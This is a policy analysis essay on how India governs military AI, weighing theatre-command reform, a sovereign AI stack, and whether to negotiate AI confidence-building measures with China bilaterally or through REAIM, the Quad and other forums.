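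The ministry also has a framework for judging whether an AI system is fit to use, called Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence. The ministry's research organisation, DRDO, announced its launch on 17 October 2024 (DRDO, 2024). The framework's five principles are reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. India still presents it abroad as its main safeguard. An Indian MP told a United Nations committee about it in October 2026, according to IANS's *India developing safeguards for AI use in defence through framework for evaluation* (2026).

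But Gowri (2025), in *Indian Defence Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a paper for the Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies in Delhi, finds no explicit, enforceable rules behind the framework and no penalties for ignoring it. India relies on each organisation's internal practices. Gowri adds that defence and intelligence bodies build their AI "in silos", without common standards for exchanging data.

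India's published figures for military AI spending are small and hard to add up. Prakash Nanda, a journalist who writes on strategic affairs, collects several in *Meeting China's Militarisation of AI* (2026), including an earlier government earmark of ₹1 billion (about $11 million) a year for military AI projects. That would be about a third of one per cent of the ₹291 billion for research and development in the 2026–27 defence budget, which totals ₹7.85 trillion. The earmark dates from 2022 at the latest and covers one department, so total spending on military AI is probably higher.

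*India Eyes ₹300 Crore Defence AI Hub* (Kaur, 2026) reported in April 2026 that the ministry and start-ups were discussing a ₹3 billion centre for defence AI. The civilian IndiaAI Mission has ₹10 billion for 2026–27, according to the Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026). The government budgeted twice that for the previous year, then cut the estimate to ₹8 billion. Military AI might therefore benefit from a fund that keeps unspent money, like the one Saxena proposed in 2024, though she did not propose it for AI.

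### Joint command or a sovereign stack

Saxena has not set out a detailed programme for Indian military AI. She does not say which systems India should build, what they should cost, or which agency should run them. Her position has to be inferred from her criticism of the PLA for treating AI as a shortcut past training and joint command, and from her advice that India move faster on its own joint commands. Together, these suggest that India should put military organisation before AI. *A Survey of Military AI Technologies* (Madhavan and Sahu, 2024), a primer by two colleagues at her institute, similarly argues that old military systems and processes hinder AI, as do flaws in the technology itself.

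Other Indian writers begin with the technology. Nanda wants a sovereign "stack" for defence, with Indian or at least trusted control of every layer, from chips and secure cloud servers to military datasets and the models trained on them. He fears that AI-enabled surveillance could let China keep up pressure on the LAC with fewer visible troops and react faster. Gowri writes that India runs open-source language models on Western cloud services, and calls an independent national cloud a strategic imperative. If a foreign supplier withdrew its service in a crisis, well-trained officers could not replace it. Saxena does not answer this argument, nor has she argued against a sovereign stack.

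The government has made more progress on the stack. On 27 October 2026 the Indian AI company Sarvam announced an agreement with the Integrated Defence Staff, the headquarters that serves all three services. IANS's *Defence Ministry arm, Sarvam sign pact for tri-service AI projects* (2026) describes shared language models, mapping and perception systems for the army, navy and air force, running on sovereign infrastructure. The work covers decision support, target acquisition and combining sensor data, with humans overseeing operational decisions. The agreement runs for five years, according to Rediff's *India's Defence Gets AI Boost With Sarvam Partnership* (2026). It is a memorandum of understanding, so it shows intent. It may help with the silos that Gowri describes, but common software cannot settle disagreements among the services over whose aircraft or missiles to use.

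That decision would fall to theatre commanders, which India does not yet have. Harinder Singh explains the plan to create them in Business Standard's *Where's the theatre-command plan headed?* (2026). India has 17 single-service commands, seven each for the army and air force and three for the navy. A war with China could involve several of them, with no officer in charge of the whole fight. The plan would merge the 17 commands into three theatres, including a Northern one at Lucknow that would face China along the entire LAC. Theatre commanders would run operations while the service chiefs recruited, trained and equipped the forces, much the same division of work that China introduced in 2016.

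Progress on theatre commands has been slow. In August 2026 the air force chief said that his service did not oppose them but wanted a gradual approach suited to India, according to The Week's *Why IAF doesn't want India to rush theaterisation?* (2026). Days later, in *A Halting Turn*, a commentary for Carnegie India, Mukherjee (2026) blamed the delay on the government for leaving the reform to the military, which led to in-fighting. On 23 October the Defence Secretary said that a blueprint was ready and awaiting approval. The Cabinet Committee on Security, which has to approve it, had not done so, according to Rediff's *Theatre Commands* (2026).

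The Chief of Defence Staff, General N.S. Raja Subramani, was more optimistic on 16 November. "Everything has been resolved," he said, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Theatre Commands an Operational Imperative* (2026). He expected the reform to be well under way before the next edition of the annual security summit where he was speaking, according to webindia123's *Theatre Commands are operational imperative, not administrative requirement* (2026). That expectation falls short of the concrete timeline Saxena asked for in June 2024.

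Her case for joint command is strong for a war in which missiles, aircraft and ground troops would have to act together, but it is weaker as a reason to delay AI. The warning system in Arunachal Pradesh worked inside one corps, and the Sarvam agreement can start before the theatre commands exist. India can adopt AI while it sets up joint command, provided that it does not build the shared software around the 17 commands it plans to abolish.

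### How long the window lasts

When Saxena describes the window as both wider and shorter, she seems to mean that India has more room to prepare while Xi replaces his purged commanders, but less time to do it. She expects the window to close at the Party Congress, about fourteen months after her article.

It is less certain that the purges give India this room. Removing generals in Beijing may make the PLA slower to plan a large war, but the airfields and missile brigades near the border remain. Local commanders can also keep up "grey-zone" pressure during a purge, and Saxena offers no evidence that Chinese activity on the LAC has fallen.

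The closing date is also doubtful, because any opening that China's military weaknesses give India could last well beyond the Congress. Saxena expects the new leadership to be "non-experienced but ever-ready", and inexperienced commanders will need time to master joint warfare. A new military commission will not by itself fix badly integrated AI systems.

India could not finish the reforms she wants within fourteen months, but it could approve the theatre commands, train more drone operators and give other corps on the LAC the kind of warning system the general described. Her deadline is most useful for decisions like these, which India has reason to take soon whether or not the PLA is distracted.

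## Whether India should negotiate AI rules with China or without it

India can approve theatre commands and train drone operators by itself, but it needs China's cooperation to make a disputed border safer, because a rule on armed drones or robots does little to protect Indian soldiers if the PLA ignores it. Armies usually handle this problem with confidence-building measures, which are agreed steps such as notifications, hotlines or limits on deployment that lower the risk that a misunderstanding leads to war. In 1996, for example, India and China agreed that neither side would open fire within two kilometres of the LAC, but they have no similar agreement on AI.

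Saxena's main comments on such rules are a few sentences near the end of her 2023 review of Paul Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds*.

### The argument in the 2023 review

Saxena cites Scharre's warning that before two countries can cooperate on military AI, they must carry out and build on the confidence-building measures they already have. She applies this to India and China, but writes that it is "easier said than done" because in the past few years China has been unwilling to negotiate with India's interests in mind. She concludes that India and China should not build these measures alone, and that global rules for AI need a multilateral effort.

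The doubt was reasonable in August 2023. India's government held that China had broken the existing border agreements by massing troops in 2020, and the two armies had not yet settled the face-offs at Depsang and Demchok.

Her conclusion, though, depends on a further premise, that breaking a promise made to many countries would hurt China more than breaking one made to India alone. Otherwise, if China won't keep a promise to India, it may not keep the same promise just because fifty other governments have signed it. The premise is plausible, since China wants developing countries to see it as a responsible power, but Saxena does not make this argument. She also says only that the two countries should not do the work "alone", which allows for direct talks alongside a wider effort.

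On this question, Saxena recommends only the multilateral effort. She also describes smaller arrangements that were already emerging, including the Quad (India, the United States, Japan and Australia) and a technology initiative that India and the United States concluded in 2023. She sees the world's AI industry dividing into a China-led camp that appeals to authoritarian regimes and a camp led by democracies, but she does not say that India should join the democratic camp or negotiate through the Quad.

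Saxena's later writing does not develop the argument. In *Ruminations & Ragers*, she covers the September 2025 Xiangshan Forum, a security conference in Beijing, and relays a call for global cooperation in governing military AI by Song Haitao, who directs an AI research institute in Shanghai. Song then immediately praised AI's "precise, all-domain situational awareness". Saxena does not comment on this or draw any advice for India. She does not appear to have taken a public position on the two main forums that have since emerged, the REAIM summits and China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

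### Signing multilateral declarations

The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits are the closest thing to the multilateral effort Saxena called for. The Netherlands and South Korea started them, and each summit has produced a non-binding declaration. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, gives the number of endorsements and the record of the two largest powers. India endorsed neither of the first two declarations, and there is no sign that it endorsed the third.

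| Summit | Text | States endorsing | China | United States | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | No | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 40 by late February | No | No | No sign of it |

The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2026) writes that China has not supported military AI norms at these summits. That is true of the last two summits, but China endorsed the 2023 text.

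India's position at the United Nations suggests why it has stayed out. It wants governments to discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In December 2023 it was one of a handful of countries that voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on these weapons, arguing that the CCW was the right forum. The treaty's members also decide by consensus, so India has a veto there that it does not have over a summit declaration.

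Nuclear weapons may be another reason. According to Fortune (2024), the Seoul text called it essential to keep human control and involvement in all actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons. RSIS reports that every nuclear-armed state, including India and China, voted against or abstained on a 2025 UN resolution about the risks of combining AI and nuclear weapons. RSIS interprets this as the states not wanting conditions on how they deploy their arsenals, but India has not given that reason itself.

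India still has good reasons to sign the declarations. Signing would commit it to little, and their principles, such as testing systems and keeping people responsible for them, resemble those in the framework India's defence ministry launched in 2024. India could influence the wording while it is still loose. Its signature would also matter more than most, because India has a large army and nuclear weapons and is not an American ally. If India joined, China would find it harder to dismiss REAIM as a project of the West and its partners.

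But the forum is losing support. Eighty-five states attended the 2026 summit, and fewer than half endorsed its text. A commission set up through REAIM had made five core recommendations, and the text left out three: a binding agreement on human control over nuclear use, a permanent mechanism for dialogue, and a central network of experts. The summit ended with no indication that there would or wouldn't be another. RSIS still thinks the forum can matter without China and the United States, because middle powers created it and can keep it going. The Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored General Assembly resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025.

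More than 160 states joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and many of them destroyed their stockpiles. The United States, China and India stayed out and kept theirs. A REAIM text could similarly change what most armies buy and how they test it, even without the largest powers. It would also give India a standard to cite when it criticises Chinese behaviour. But Indian patrols would still need a promise from the Chinese army itself to know whether a nearby Chinese robot will fire.

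### Working through the Quad

The Quad's four governments can agree faster than eighty-five can, and they can share technical methods they would not show to a larger group. They could agree, for instance, on how to test a targeting system or when an officer must approve a strike, and then practise those rules in joint exercises. India would also build closer ties with the countries that control much of the supply of advanced chips and chipmaking tools.

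Saxena's review gives more modest examples, a Quad Senior Cyber Group and joint principles on cybersecurity and secure software, none of which sets rules for weapons. The India-US initiative was meant to connect the two countries' researchers and companies, and the two governments replaced it with TRUST in 2025.

The Quad also has little to offer on the border. India is the only member that shares a land border with China, and China takes no part in the group's agreements. The group could make India's systems safer and better, which might deter the PLA but would not necessarily lower the risk of misreading. India cannot count on American enthusiasm for rules either. The United States declined to endorse the 2026 REAIM text, and Brookings (2026) describes the country as opposed to formal structures for global AI governance, though perhaps willing to support voluntary cooperation.

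This also weakens the idea that states divide into two camps. In 2023 Saxena could point to Japan and the Netherlands, which had backed American controls on selling chip technology to China, and to authoritarian governments willing to import China's surveillance model. Those divisions are real, but they don't predict which states will sign which agreements. In A Coruña, 40 states signed, but neither China nor the United States did. The founding members of China's new AI organisation include Russia and Pakistan, but also Indonesia, which is a democracy.

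### China's proposals and India's middle path

China has made its own proposals for governing AI. In November 2025 it published a white paper on arms control that included, for the first time, a chapter on space, cyberspace and AI. The white paper says that humans must remain the ultimate decision-makers in war. Mokry (2025), in *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, reads the white paper as a sign that China wants to shape new security norms.

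It is unclear what a commitment to human control would stop the PLA from doing. The Takshashila Institution's *Disarmament with Chinese Characteristics* (2025) expects China to interpret human control as supervision, where a person watches the machine and can step in, rather than as a requirement that a person approve each attack. That interpretation would leave a lot of room for swarms and automated targeting. The phrase "rules with human, actions without human", which Saxena found on people.cn, suggests a similar interpretation.

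China's definitions also leave the PLA room to develop autonomous weapons. At the CCW talks, Chinese delegates insist that such weapons must stay under meaningful human control, according to *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, an article from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point. But in a 2018 position paper for those talks, China described autonomous weapons as ones that, among other things, nobody can stop once they start and that learn to exceed what people expect of them. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the PLA would lose very little by giving it up.

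SIPRI's history of China's statements records a more specific commitment in 2024, when China and the United States affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Only weeks earlier, China had declined to endorse the Seoul text, which contained much the same principle. So China will sometimes accept in a bilateral deal what it refuses at a summit, which counts against Saxena's preference for the multilateral route. But this deal was with the United States, and China may not treat India as an equal in the same way. SIPRI adds that the 2025 white paper went back to a broader phrase, human control over "relevant weapon systems", which lets China decide which systems are relevant.

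China's largest proposal is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it put forward in July 2025. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. WAICO's stated aims are international cooperation and AI that is beneficial, safe and fair, and they do not mention weapons. In late October China's foreign ministry was still inviting other countries to join, according to People's Daily's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026).

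India has stayed out of China's global AI body. Before a regional summit in China in 2025, Outlook Business' *India Signals Cautious Backing for China's Global AI Body* expected India to welcome dialogue on AI governance without becoming a member, and it was not among the 29 signatories a year later. An opinion piece, The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), suggests security concerns and geopolitical alignments as possible reasons. It warns that India risks isolation, since many of its partners in BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, have joined. Staying out may really hurt India in civilian AI, but it matters little for the border as long as the organisation leaves military AI alone.

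India has also promoted its own process through the AI Impact Summit, which it hosted in February 2026. More than 90 countries, including China and the United States, signed the summit's declaration, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*. This Delhi Declaration is voluntary and covers civilian matters, and it does not appear to set rules for armed forces. Brookings saw the summit as a move away from AI safety and towards adoption and development. India got both powers to sign the same text, which REAIM failed to do that same month, but it did so by leaving out military AI, the subject on which they are least likely to agree.

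The Delhi summit is also the best argument for India to stay uncommitted. A country that belongs to neither side can host both, buy from both and wait to see which rules last. Chatham House's *The India–China reset will continue at the BRICS summit* (2026) observes that wars and great-power rivalry have made India's long-standing hedging look wise, and that other countries increasingly want to copy it. Because military AI is changing quickly, a government that accepts detailed limits now may regret them in three years.

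India may find it harder to hedge between the United States and China. In August 2026 a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about an American plan to write to countries that had signed a joint statement on AI partnership, telling them not to join conflicting mechanisms as well. The ministry replied that every country has the right to choose its partners, according to Xinhua's *Китай выступает против блокового противостояния в сфере ИИ* (2026). The exchange did not name India, but such a demand would most affect countries that work with both powers. Staying uncommitted also would not change the situation on the LAC, where there are more armed machines each year and no agreed way to handle an accident.

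### What the thaw is worth

China's conduct since 2023 is a test of Saxena's doubt. China and India reached an agreement on patrols in October 2024, a little over a year after her review. Modi went to China in August 2025, and Xi attended the BRICS summit in New Delhi in September 2026, where the two leaders met on the sidelines. It was Xi's first visit to India in seven years, according to Semafor's *China's Xi Jinping likely to attend BRICS summit in India* (2026).

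At the summit, China proposed cooperation on open-source AI. *China, India share objective interests in AI co-op* (Deng, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese analysts who see common interests in AI applications, open-source technology and digital infrastructure. None of these areas is military. The analysts add that the two countries first need more political trust. *Xi's open-source AI pitch* (Hindustan Times, 2026) presents the offer as a reminder of why India prefers a path between Washington and Beijing.

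Most Indian analysts doubt that the relationship has fundamentally changed. *The Dragon Dances Again* (2026), from CENJOWS, a military think tank in Delhi, calls the leaders' language "controlled ambiguity" and says the 2020 conflict remains structurally unresolved. It links Xi's visit to shifts among the great powers rather than to any settlement with India. If that is right, the thaw began partly because relations between Washington and Beijing worsened, and it could end just as easily if they improve. Manoj Kewalramani, who heads the Takshashila Institution's Indo-Pacific programme, told Masih (2025), in *'India-China Won't Go Back To What It Was'*, that China would use coercion but also dialogue on its own terms. Saxena seems to be sceptical too, as her Takshashila Institution page lists a recent blog post called "Modi-Xi Meet Again, But Not Much Changes".

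The 2024 agreement narrows Saxena's claim, but the thaw doesn't refute it. China took more than four years to reach the agreement and gave up little of its military position, but it did negotiate with India over specific places. The older rule against gunfire has also mostly held, even at Galwan. China's record is poor on broad commitments to restraint and somewhat better on narrow rules that serve both armies.

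The strongest argument for talking to China directly about military AI is that only China can make promises about Chinese machines, and it has its own reasons to avoid an accidental war at an altitude of 5,000 metres. Jiang writes in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* that Beijing is increasingly worried about "cross-domain entanglement", in which new technologies blur the line between older and newer kinds of warfare. A government with that worry might accept some limits.

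India would have to choose the subject of such talks carefully. A ban on autonomous weapons near the LAC would be almost impossible to check, because a robot under remote control looks the same as one that picks its own targets, and a software update can turn one into the other. Soldiers can see whether a robot carries a rifle and how close it is. The two armies could agree to keep armed ground robots a fixed distance from the line, give notice of large drone exercises, and use their existing hotlines when a machine strays across the line. These measures would not require China to reveal its algorithms, and an Indian patrol with binoculars or a surveillance drone could catch many violations of the distance rule.

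Rules like these would also fit Saxena's demand that each side keep its promises, because India would find out within a season whether China was complying. A multilateral text could support these rules by making human responsibility for weapons the normal expectation, but it would not set the distances, list the telephone numbers or name the passes.
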